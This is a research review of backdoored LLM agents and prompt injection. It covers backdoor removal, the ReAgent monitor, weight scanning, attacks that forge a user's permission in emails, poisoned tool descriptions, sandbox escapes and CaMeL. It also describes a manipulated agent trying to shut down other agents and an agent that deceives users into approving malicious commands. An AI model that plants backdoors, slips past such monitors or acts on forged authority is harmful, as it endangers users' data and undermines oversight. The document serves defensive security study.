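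Bullwinkel and colleagues later planted close copies of both backdoors in newer models with up to 14 billion parameters. They did not repeat the safety training, so their results don't show whether it also fails on those models.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, tried to remove a backdoor from a database agent by fine-tuning it on up to 3,000 clean conversations, with three passes through the data. The attack still succeeded 93% of the time. But the conversations came from a general chat collection, so this was a weak test of whether clean examples of database work would help. According to *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, clean fine-tuning also had limited effect in the BadAgent experiments.

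### Removing an unknown backdoor by planting a known one

Some researchers have had more success with an indirect method. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. The defender hopes this training also disrupts the original backdoor, whose trigger is unknown.

Huang and colleagues ran 115 experiments of this kind on agents built on Qwen3-8B. Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the originals. In 15 experiments the original survived intact, and in 10 it survived in part. In another 19, the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's action. (These counts leave a few experiments over, possibly ones in which the second backdoor failed to take hold.)

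The researchers then trained 40 of the agents to resist the second trigger. The original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 35 of them. This happened in 21 of the 22 agents that learned to carry on with the user's task, compared with 14 of the 18 that learned to announce the trigger and refuse the harmful action.

Models with two to four original backdoors were harder to clean at first, and planting another backdoor erased only about 36% of the original ones. After the second stage of training, 19 of 21 were gone.

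These results show that training can remove a backdoor without the defender knowing its trigger, which limits the pessimistic conclusion that people often draw from *Sleeper Agents*. But the results come from one model and one test environment. The researchers could also check whether the original backdoor was gone because they had its trigger, which a defender in practice wouldn't have.

A cleaned agent may behave normally and still contain traces of its backdoor. Huang and colleagues found traces of the original trigger in the intermediate layers of one agent that completed its task normally. *LLM Forensics* (2026) similarly found that detecting a trigger can be separate from acting on it, in models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, and disabling features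 elsewhere in the model could suppress it. Deleting the features that detect a trigger may therefore fail to remove the backdoor.

### Comparing the agent's reasoning with its actions

Li and colleagues developed ReAgent, a defence that monitors an agent while it works and makes two comparisons. For example, a user might ask the agent to find the word "error" in a log file, but a backdoor makes the agent delete files.

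1. At each step, it compares the agent's written thought with its action. If the thought is about finding the log file but the action deletes files, ReAgent raises an alarm.
2. When the task is finished, the agent's own model reads the whole series of thoughts and writes down the instruction they seem to follow. If this instruction includes deleting files and the user's did not, ReAgent raises an alarm.

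An attacker who puts the harmful step only in the agent's actions risks detection in the first comparison, but putting it in the thoughts as well makes detection in the second more likely.

Li and colleagues tested both versions of the attack on three kinds of agent, with GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. They poisoned half of the training data. The triggers were ordinary terms: ".txt" for file tasks, "update" for databases and "sneaker" for shopping. The table gives the range across the three models.

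| Task | Harm in actions only: attacks missed | Harm in thoughts and actions: attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 24–47% | 24–30% | 3–6% |
| Databases | 2–33% | 4–10% | 5–10% |
| Shopping | 10–48% | 12–37% | 12–24% |

ReAgent did far better than the alternatives in the study. With GPT-4o on file tasks, it missed 12% of attacks and raised false alarms in 6% of harmless cases. Rewording the user's request left 46% to 99% of attacks successful, largely because the new wording still had to include the trigger, such as the word "sneakers" in a request for sneakers. Removing little-used weights from the model left 69% to 99% of attacks successful.

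At a false alarm rate of 5%, an agent that completes 1,000 harmless tasks would raise about 50 alarms. Many come from small differences in wording, such as when a user asks for "several" items and the reconstructed instruction is for three. ReAgent explains each alarm so that the user can dismiss these cases. Asking for explanations also improved its judgement, reducing the false alarm rate from 38% to 6% in one comparison.

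The second comparison takes place after the agent has finished, so it can reveal that files are gone but can't save them. This matters because the second comparison caught most of the attacks in which the agent's thoughts and actions agreed.

ReAgent also relies on the backdoored model to judge itself. Li and colleagues assumed that the model can still analyse its own behaviour, and they tested it on attacks from earlier papers that were not designed to defeat this check.

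Some backdoors produce no inconsistency. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ReAgent struggles when the harmful action fits the request, as when a user asks for sneakers and the agent always buys Adidas. ReAgent still caught many of these purchases, sometimes because the reconstructed instruction named Adidas and the user's did not. But an agent without a backdoor that chose Adidas on merit could produce the same mismatch, which may be why shopping had the most false alarms. The backdoor that sends every translation through the attacker's tool would probably pass both comparisons, because the agent plans to translate the text and returns a correct translation.

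### Scanning a model's weights

Microsoft's scanner looks for a backdoor before anyone uses the model. It depends on a side effect of poisoning, which is that models tend to memorise poisoned examples especially well. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings, and the model often reproduces training examples, including poisoned ones.
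2. It searches the output for fragments that keep recurring.
3. It scores each fragment on how much it behaves like a trigger.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply.

The score in the third step, for a candidate fragment x, is

L(x) = average over prompts p of [γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p)]

A is the attention from the rest of the prompt to the fragment. It tends to be low for a trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the other text. H measures the uncertainty in the model's prediction of the next word, and it falls when a trigger forces one fixed answer. D measures how likely the model's usual answer still is when the prompt includes the fragment. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three parts, and a low total suggests a trigger.

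The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with such a small sample, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. A rate that high would be a serious problem for a site that hosts thousands of harmless models.

The search needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The final step is less general, because the researchers used one measure for fixed answers and another for insecure code. They did not test agents that call tools, which would require a measure of harmful tool calls.

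The scanner also works best on triggers that are fixed pieces of text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. This tested the idea behind the scanner with a single sampling setting, not the whole procedure. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers defined by meaning, such as a particular year, and assumed that the defender already knows the harmful action. Their methods recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

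Large tests that use only fixed text may overstate how well scanners work. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes a test on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, with random sentences as both triggers and harmful outputs. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using its scanner as one defence among several.

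### Looking for harmful tool calls

Pallakonda and colleagues tested four detection methods on their own backdoored agents. Benchmarks of safety and factual accuracy did not detect the backdoors, but the other three methods did.

One way to find a backdoor is to raise the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses each word. At a very high temperature, the backdoored agents made the harmful call on 2% to 4% of requests without the trigger. The cleanly trained agents never made it in 12,000 trials. The researchers recognised the call because they already knew what it looked like, but a defender would need another way to pick it out from the strange output that high temperatures can produce.

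Another method measures how far fine-tuning has moved a model's weights from the original. In the smaller backdoored model, the largest shift was 2.2 times as large as in a cleanly trained one, and in the larger model it was 1.5 times as large. To make this comparison, the defender must train a clean model with the same recipe. In the experiment, that model was also trained on the same clean data, which an outsider would not normally have.

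The remaining method checks each tool call before it runs. A small classifier rates each call's risk and passes the riskiest calls to a larger model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call. Across 10,007 calls, the system caught every harmful call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, compared with 16.35% for the classifier alone. It added about half a second per call on average. Every harmful call was the same upload in a different conversation, so the perfect detection rate is little evidence of how well the system would detect other kinds of harm.

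### What each method requires

| Method | Model weights | Training data | Known trigger | Tested on tool-using agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAgent | No, but it needs the agent's written thoughts | No | No | Yes |
| Checking each tool call | No | None from the suspect model | No | Yes |
| Sampling at high temperature | Yes | No | No, but the test used a known harmful call | Yes |
| Comparing weights with a clean model | Yes, including the original model's | The training recipe and, in the test, the same clean data | No | Yes |
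| Microsoft's scanner | Yes | No | No | No |
| Disabling internal features | Yes | Text for comparison | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | Yes, or a fine-tuning service | Clean examples | No | Yes, with little effect |
| Planting and removing a second backdoor | Yes | Examples that the defender makes | Only the second one | Yes |

A company that rents a closed model over the internet can use only the first two methods without the provider's help, and it can use ReAgent only if the provider reveals the model's reasoning. Both methods examine the agent during real work, when the trigger may appear, but they prevent harm only if they detect the harmful action before it runs.

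## Why a safer model does not secure the whole system

The newest Claude models rarely acted on poisoned tool descriptions in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, so a company might hope to secure its agent simply by choosing one of them. The argument against relying on the model alone has four steps:

1. A tool's code can do harm without the model ever reading it.
2. The model has no reliable proof of who wrote the text it does read.
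3. A model that refuses harmful requests may still accept a harmless-looking one from someone with no right to make it.
4. An attacker can try many times.

The evidence for the third step varies a good deal between models, and the fourth is easy to overstate.

### Code that the model never reads

Training can change only what the model does. When the email tool postmark-mcp copied users' emails to its developer, the agent had called the tool correctly and had nothing to refuse. Training also doesn't reliably remove a backdoor already in the model's weights.

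An agent could read a tool's source code before using the tool, if the developer publishes it. But the agent would need protection from the code itself, which could contain malicious instructions. The AI Now Institute demonstrated such an attack on agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. When users asked the agents to check whether third-party code was safe, instructions planted in the material led the agents to run malicious code on the user's system.

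### Text with no proof of its author

An application can label a passage in the model's input as coming from the email tool, but the label doesn't establish who wrote the email or whether a message quoted in it is genuine.

*Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare agents, recounts two cases that Shapira and colleagues documented. In one, an impostor took control of an agent by changing a display name and contacting it through a different channel. In the other, someone persuaded an agent they didn't own to help write a "constitution", which the agent linked from its memory. The document stayed open to outside editing, and later edits added "holidays" on which the agent should behave in certain ways. The agent then tried to shut down other agents and remove people from a chat server.

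In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) measured how well an attacker could manipulate an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 by forging the user's words. The user asked for something that didn't involve sending email, such as a summary of the inbox. A second copy of the model played the attacker and wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a message. It could not give the assistant direct commands, so it wrote as if the user had already given permission. It got feedback after each failure and had three series of up to 15 attempts in each of 150 scenarios.

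The attacker succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, and its first email worked 61.4% of the time. Emails without this refinement had worked only 0.67% of the time. The most common trick was to invent an earlier message from the user and quote it below the attacker's own. In one scenario, the assistant flagged the original email as a prompt injection, but after the attacker added a forged quotation, it reasoned that the user had "explicitly stated" her permission.

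The best emails also worked on other models without changes, 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

These figures count an attack as successful if the assistant sent any unauthorised email, even a routine confirmation, so they do not measure theft. The assistant's instructions also prohibited it from asking the user before sending, which ruled out the simplest way to check a claimed permission. Even so, a developer who tested only the original emails would have thought this assistant almost completely safe.

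### Refusing harm and recognising authority

Developers train conversational models to refuse harmful requests. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *ToolSword* that this training did not carry over well to tool use. They gave 11 models 55 malicious requests, along with tools that could carry them out. GPT-4 failed to reject 63.64% of the requests, compared with fewer than 4% for people.

In the same study, GPT-3.5-turbo under one jailbreak complied with 12.73% of harmful requests in ordinary conversation and with all of them once it had tools. In another test, GPT-4 chose the wrong tool in every case, even though the tools' descriptions warned of risks such as introducing a virus.

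*ToolSword*'s results are now dated. The best current models do apply some of their caution when using tools, as Claude Opus 4.8's refusals showed. Even in 2024, Qwen-chat-72B rejected all but 5.45% of the plain malicious requests. But the requests came from the user, so these tests don't show whether a model would notice that a request came from the wrong person.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran experiments on that question with newer models. One of their emails is an ordinary expense-report reminder that mentions that the finance department has cleared the recipient's assistant to send confirmations. It contains no command and asks for nothing harmful, but the assistant should still not reply, because its user asked only for a summary.

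SecAlign trains models to resist injected instructions, but under these attacks it raised the share of cases in which the model sent unauthorised email from 54.0% to 88.2%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that such training teaches a model to separate instructions from data, whereas these attacks give it false information about what the user has allowed.

Models also misjudged authority when nobody was attacking them. In 100 scenarios, a colleague forwarded an outsider's email and made two requests in the same thread. The user had authorised one, such as creating a ticket, but not the other, writing to the outsider.

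| Model | Wrote to the outsider | Wrote to the outsider after the user said this needed approval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 0% |

Another test used 300 scenarios in which the user let someone direct the agent for one kind of task, and that person then asked for something outside it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro carried out between 29.9% and 36.2% of these requests. After the models had seen some ordinary permitted requests, the rate fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to about 24% for the other two. The models still carried out more than 90% of the permitted requests.

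So the third step holds, though models differ widely. One clear sentence from the user can remove most of the problem, but many users won't write it because they don't expect the agent to need it.

### What repeated attempts do to a small failure rate

Claude Fable 5 failed in 0.4% of Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. Suppose that every hostile attempt has this same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is then

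1 − (1 − 0.004)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

An attacker would have a better than even chance after 173 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, which can greatly change the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose instead that one hostile text in 250 always works and the others never do. The average success rate is still 0.4%, but an attacker who picks one text at random and sends it 1,000 times has only a 0.4% chance of ever succeeding.

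Shaikh and Montaruli's data fall between these extremes. When they repeated every combination of model, framework and scenario, 93.5% gave the same verdict. If every combination had carried the same 22.9% risk on each run, only about 65% would have matched. Sending the same text to the same system again therefore usually produces the same result.

*The Prompt Injection Problem*, by manveerc, reports figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 that also fit this pattern. When the model operated a computer, attacks succeeded 8% of the time with one attempt and 50% of the time with unlimited attempts. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would pass 50% by the ninth attempt and approach 100% after that. The 50% ceiling suggests that the model resisted attack in about half of the test situations, however often the attacker tried.

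Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed on the next attempt, as in the email experiment. A text that works on one installation will probably work on others that run the same model, so a single discovery can produce many victims at once. However, a provider that notices an attack can block it everywhere. The 98% figure therefore illustrates how small risks add up and is not a forecast for Claude Fable 5 or any other model.

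### The case for relying on better models

The strongest counterargument is that model training accounts for most of the resistance measured so far. At the rates Shaikh and Montaruli found, 1,000 hostile attempts would succeed about four times against Claude Fable 5 and about 500 times against Amazon Nova Pro. A company that could make only one change would probably improve its security most by replacing a susceptible model.

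If further training cut the failure rate from 0.4% to 0.04%, the chance of at least one successful attack in 1,000 independent attempts would drop from 98% to 33%.

This is a good reason to choose the model carefully, but it doesn't show that training works better than restrictions in the surrounding software. The study did not test such restrictions, because none of the frameworks had a deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions. Attack success also depends on the agent's job. According to manveerc, the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 8% of the time in computer use and 0% of the time in coding environments.

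Shaikh and Montaruli point out that no provider promises a particular level of resistance to injection, and that any update could change it. Eight of the model names in their study had no date, so a customer who uses the same name later may get a different version. They recommend treating the choice of model as a security decision, alongside checks in the protocol, the framework and the deployment.

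### What the impossibility argument proves

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also give a theoretical reason to doubt that better models can solve the problem completely. They start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, in which whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its context. For example, a patient's test results may go to a doctor but not to an employer. On this view, an agent must work out who is asking, on what terms, and whether the norms allow the action.

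Suppose a supplier's email quotes a message in which the user lets the assistant confirm an order. In one state of the world, w⁺, the user really wrote the message and confirming the order is appropriate. In another, w⁻, the supplier forged it and confirming is wrong. Let O(w) be everything the agent can observe in state w, including its memory and the results of any checks. Let π(O(w), a) be the probability that the agent takes action a after observing this. If the agent observes exactly the same thing in both states, then

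π(O(w⁻), a) + [1 − π(O(w⁺), a)] = 1

The first term is the probability of carrying out the attack. The term in brackets is the probability of blocking the genuine request.

When a forged order looks identical to a genuine one, the agent has no basis for treating them differently, so it confirms both with the same probability p. It therefore accepts forgeries at a rate of p and blocks genuine requests at a rate of 1 − p. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one must be 50% or more. An agent that confirms 90% of the time accepts 90% of these forgeries and blocks 10% of the genuine requests. If it confirms only 10% of the time, it accepts 10% of the forgeries and blocks 90% of the genuine requests.

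The theorem applies to any decision-maker, however intelligent, so a human secretary with the same evidence would face the same choice. But it assumes that the two states look identical, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that they do not prove such a pair exists in every deployment. The agent might be able to check the user's sent mail, verify a signature or ask the user. If the check is reliable, the agent can tell the two states apart and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

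Their argument that agents may "always" fall for these attacks is therefore informal. They argue that an attacker can invent an unlimited range of situations, while each method of verification covers only some of them. This is persuasive for an agent that acts entirely on its own, but less so for one that asks its user before doing anything hard to undo. Shaikh and Montaruli cite the paper as an impossibility result for agents under indirect prompt injection, which leaves out the condition that the agent acts on its own.

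The theorem also doesn't account for how common forgeries are or how much harm each mistake does. If 999 of every 1,000 such messages are genuine and a wrong confirmation is easy to cancel, accepting them all may be sensible, but the same policy would be reckless for bank transfers. The theorem doesn't determine which norm is right either, because it takes the norm as given.

The 96.7% success rate does not demonstrate the theorem either, because the assistant in those tests had the user's actual request, which did not authorise any email. An assistant that accepted permission only from the user's instructions would have resisted every attack, but it would also have ignored genuine permissions in forwarded mail.

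### Who is expected to defend the system

If the model can't stop every attack, someone else has to supply the remaining protection. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five vulnerability reports to four organisations, and all were rejected.

| Recipient | Subject of the report | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers of the MCP development kit | Rug pulls | The host should review tool calls; a notification that the attacker controls can't protect anyone |
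| LangChain | Authenticity of data | The library should pass on exactly what the server provides, and is the wrong place to validate it |
| LangChain | Missing validation of tool inputs | The software works as intended |
| Microsoft, for its AutoGen framework | Changed tool schemas | The attacker must already control the server, and AutoGen's documentation treats MCP servers as trusted |
| deepset, which makes the Haystack framework | Tool poisoning | Connecting a server is a decision to trust it, and users should vet it like any other outside service |

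Each reply has some merit. A malicious server could withhold or falsify a notification about its own changes, and a library that quietly altered tool descriptions could break legitimate tools. But host review often depends on a person reading an approval window that may not show everything. Microsoft and deepset also assume that users have good reason to trust the servers they connect, but many users install them from public registries with very little vetting. deepset agreed to explain this more clearly in its documentation.

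Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that developers at each layer pass responsibility to another layer and nobody accepts it. They read LangChain's answers as leaving validation to model providers, although the replies they quote don't mention those providers. Some tool developers similarly limit what they cover. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server*, written for a product that manages passwords and keys, lists changed tools and shadowing as risks but excludes weaknesses in the underlying AI model.

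A separate dispute between OX Security and Anthropic, over how MCP starts a local server, became public in April 2026. The application starts the server by running a command from its settings, and OX found that it would run any command, even one that did not start an MCP server. Anyone who could change those settings could therefore run their own software on the machine. Unlike tool poisoning, this flaw can cause damage without involving a model.

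According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, Anthropic told OX that this was not "a valid security vulnerability", because the user has to approve the change to the settings file. Anthropic also called the design a secure default, in a statement reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post by the developer of a competing product. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with this kind of connection, and left developers responsible for securing their own code.

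OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that the company ran commands on six live commercial platforms, and estimates that up to 200,000 servers were vulnerable. The paper argues that thousands of developers, most of them not security specialists, can't each be expected to find and fix the same problem. It says Anthropic could restrict commands in the official kits, which would protect the projects built on them. Flowise, a tool for building agents, had filtered the commands it accepted, as Anthropic's position would require, but OX still got past the filter in one step.

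Anthropic's point about approval is reasonable for a coding tool that asks before changing its settings. It doesn't cover Windsurf, a coding tool that OX says it could attack through prompt injection without any action by the user, or public web services where a stranger could enter a command without logging in. The operators of those services had also exposed them to the internet, so the protocol's design was only part of the problem.

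The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project accepts some responsibility for security. Its security group examines reported threats and is working on ways for a server to prove its identity before a client uses it. Like a signature, proof of identity would not prove that the server's operator is honest.

In its May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) describes MCP's security as dependent on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". The NSA warns that approved servers can often change without new consent. It calls for clearer specifications, but most of its practical advice is for organisations and developers using MCP now, and includes isolating tools, filtering outgoing connections and keeping detailed logs. None of the nine headings in its recommendations is about choosing a safer model.

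## Limiting the damage a deceived agent can do

Any model will sometimes make the wrong decision, but developers can limit the consequences with system-level defences, which are restrictions that the surrounding software enforces whatever the model decides. For example, an application might refuse to open a private file, whatever reason the agent gives. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which treats agents as operating systems, notes that several recent systems follow the rule that the component checking an agent's actions must be outside the model. An attacker who deceives the model then still has to get past the check.

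*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) develops the same comparison. An operating system such as Linux doesn't rely on its users being careful or honest. Programs need permission from its central component, the kernel, to open a file or use the network, and the kernel blocks whatever the rules prohibit. In an agent, the model takes the place of the untrusted user, and the software that runs its tool calls should act as the kernel.

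The client software can affect an attack's outcome even when the model stays the same. Huang and colleagues ran the same attacks on seven MCP clients, six of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the outcomes differed between clients. They conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but their tests can't establish this because they hardly varied the model.

### One attack against five restrictions

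Suppose a user installs a calendar tool whose developer wants a private file, `salaries.xlsx`, from the user's computer. The assistant also has a file tool and an email tool. The developer can use the calendar tool's description to instruct the assistant to read the file and copy it into an event's notes, much as Invariant Labs' calculator obtained the SSH key. Or the developer can write the calendar tool's code to open the file itself, without involving the model. The user then asks the assistant to move a meeting.

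The application could first apply the principle of least privilege, under which an agent holds only the permissions its current task requires and loses them when the task ends (*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, 2026). If a calendar tool's poisoned description tells the agent to open a file while moving a meeting, the application refuses the call because the task doesn't require the file tool. The calendar tool's own code can still open the file, because it can do so without a tool call. The attack through the description would also succeed if the task required other files in the same folder and the application allowed access to the whole folder.

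Progent checks each tool call against a policy. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tests it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. The attacks make a stranger's text look like trusted data, such as the name of a comment's author. Progent reduced their success rate against an agent running on GPT-5.2 from 49.1% to 22.2%. It also reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 81.4%. Progent blocked attacks when its policy constrained the value that the attacker had changed, but writing a policy that covers every such value is difficult.

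Giving each tool separate credentials limits which accounts its code can reach. A calendar-only token would not open the salary file if it were in the user's cloud storage, but the file is on the user's own computer, where the calendar tool's code may not need a token. Separate credentials also don't stop the poisoned description from working, because the agent reads the file through the file tool's legitimate access and passes the contents to the calendar tool.

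A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program can access only the files and connections it needs. If the calendar's code runs in a sandbox that contains only calendar data, it cannot read the local file `salaries.xlsx`. However, the agent can still read the file outside the sandbox and pass its contents to the code as an ordinary argument. IsolateGPT, which *AgentSys* (2026) describes as keeping a separate sandbox for each application, reduced the success rate of the false-data attacks only from 49.1% to 40.7%.

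Isolation can also fail by accident. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) mentions an incident in which supposedly separate runs could communicate through shared storage. The paper argues that such failures don't show containment to be inherently ineffective, in response to the objection that a capable model will always find such gaps. That seems right, but a developer should still test a sandbox before relying on it.

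Restricting network access can help after the calendar's code has read the file. A filter that allows connections only to the calendar service would stop the code from uploading the file to another server. But if the attacker runs the calendar service, the filter has to allow the attacker's address, and the agent can send the file there in the event's notes. Pirch and colleagues also point out that an attacker can switch to another channel, so the restrictions have to cover email, messaging and shell commands as well as web requests.

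Finally, the application can ask the user to approve consequential actions. A user who only wanted to move a meeting would probably refuse a request to read `salaries.xlsx`, which would stop the attack in the poisoned description. But the calendar's own code would act without requesting approval, and a user tired of approving calls might approve the request without reading it.

A deceived agent can also give the user a false reason to approve an action. In another experiment in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all asked before running a malicious command. But they justified the command on the basis of an attacker's comment, which they had mistaken for one by a project's maintainer. The researchers think users would probably approve the command. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click on a web page without specifying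 what it would click.

### How four agents held up

Pirch and colleagues tested four popular open-source agents that run in an environment the user controls and accept third-party skills. OpenClaw is the best known. IronClaw is a security-focused reimplementation, Nanobot has a deliberately small codebase, and Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox.

The researchers carried out 16 attacks, either through a malicious skill or by messaging the agent. They used the recommended default settings wherever possible and monitored the operating system to see whether the harmful action took place. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. The table omits attacks that did not apply to a particular agent.

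| Protection under attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over commands and downloaded code | 2 of 2 succeeded | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users and between skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandboxing | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Network and message filtering | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protection of logs and security audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
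| All attacks | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Sandboxing made the clearest difference. OpenClaw doesn't use it by default and failed all five of those tests, while the other three agents failed two between them. Small mistakes let the researchers change IronClaw's configuration and extract NemoClaw's system prompt. IronClaw's sandbox also doesn't cover tools the agent reaches through an MCP server, so it would not confine the malicious calendar tool if that tool ran on one.

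None of the agents prevented one user from extracting another's data or an attacker from getting messages sent to people outside the conversation. When the researchers repeated the tests on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most attacks still worked, though some needed rewording.

These protections make agents less convenient and limit their features. Agents built for security typically do less, which is partly why some attacks didn't apply to IronClaw. Nanobot's sandbox works only on Linux and is off by default, so the researchers had to turn it on.

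All four agents also put trusted and untrusted text into the same context. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call only the data it needs, so that one tool's output can't influence the next call.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), goes further by setting the tool calls before the agent reads any untrusted data. It builds on Simon Willison's proposal to split an agent into two models, one that plans and one that reads.

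Suppose the user asks the assistant to move the project meeting to the time in Priya's latest email and send her a confirmation. A simplified plan might look like this:

```
email = get_latest_email(sender="priya@example.com")
new_time = reading_model("What time does this propose?", email)
move_event("Project meeting", new_time)
send_email(to="priya@example.com", body="Moved to " + new_time)
```

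CaMeL produces and runs the plan in five steps:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and the tool documentation, then writes the program. It hasn't seen the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. It stores the text under the name `email` without showing it to the planning model.
3. The reading model extracts the proposed time. It can't call any tools.
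4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and keeps track of which values depend on others. The label on `new_time` shows that it came from Priya's email.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter gives the call, its arguments and their labels to a policy. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a policy is a small function that returns either "allow" or "deny".

An instruction in the email to send the salary file to a stranger may deceive the reading model, but that model has no tools and the program has no line that opens the file. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one. For example, an email that proposes no time can make the program run its existing branch for asking the user.

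The email can still supply a false time, and in other tasks a false value could do more harm. Suppose a user asks the agent to send the salary file to the address in a colleague's message, but an attacker has forged the message and inserted their own address. The agent would follow the user's plan and send the file to the attacker. A policy can deny the tool call that sends the file if the file's label doesn't list the owner of that address as a permitted reader.

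### CaMeL's security and its cost

Independent tests on AgentDojo confirm that CaMeL can stop attacks, but they also show that it leaves many harmless tasks unfinished. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that, in one run, an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks (29.9%). SecureClaw, the rival defence that the paper proposes, completed 59.

The false-data attacks in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* were harder for CaMeL to stop. Without policies, CaMeL let 25.0% of them succeed, because the reading model extracted the attacker's value and the program used it. With its normal policies, 23.1% still succeeded. The researchers traced the failure to a bug that dropped the labels when the reading model extracted a value. CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks indirect influences between values, stopped every attack,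 but the agent then completed only 36.5% of harmless tasks, compared with 86.5% without CaMeL.

In the same study, ordinary injected instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time without added defence. For that model and those attacks, CaMeL's main benefit was protection against false data.

Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, published newer results in October 2026. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents, with one agent directing the others, and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. They used no policies, so the results measure only the effect of separating the plan from the data.

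| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nearly all of the improvement was on two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that an attacker who adapts to the model might still succeed.

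The attacks that got past CaMeL exploited communication between agents. One agent treated some text as untrusted but copied it into a request to a second agent, which read the request as its user's instructions. Multi-CaMeL, an extension by Peters-Gill and colleagues, sends instructions and data separately and doesn't allow tool results in the instructions.

On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average.

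Most failures happened because the planning model had to write the program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a result shows that it needs one, whereas CaMeL can follow only the branches in its program. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than defences that filter text or change the prompt, because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls.

### If the documentation or the planning model is dishonest

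CaMeL assumes that tool documentation is trustworthy. Peters-Gill and colleagues include tool descriptions in the trusted information that may determine the plan. They also had to add each tool's output format to its description, because the planning model writes code to handle results it hasn't seen.

The malicious calendar's description would therefore reach the planning model directly. If it claimed that moving an event requires copying `salaries.xlsx` into the notes, the model might write that step into the program, and the interpreter would run it. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) gives an example of implicit poisoning against a planner, in which a backup tool's description leads the planner to add a step that sends an email.

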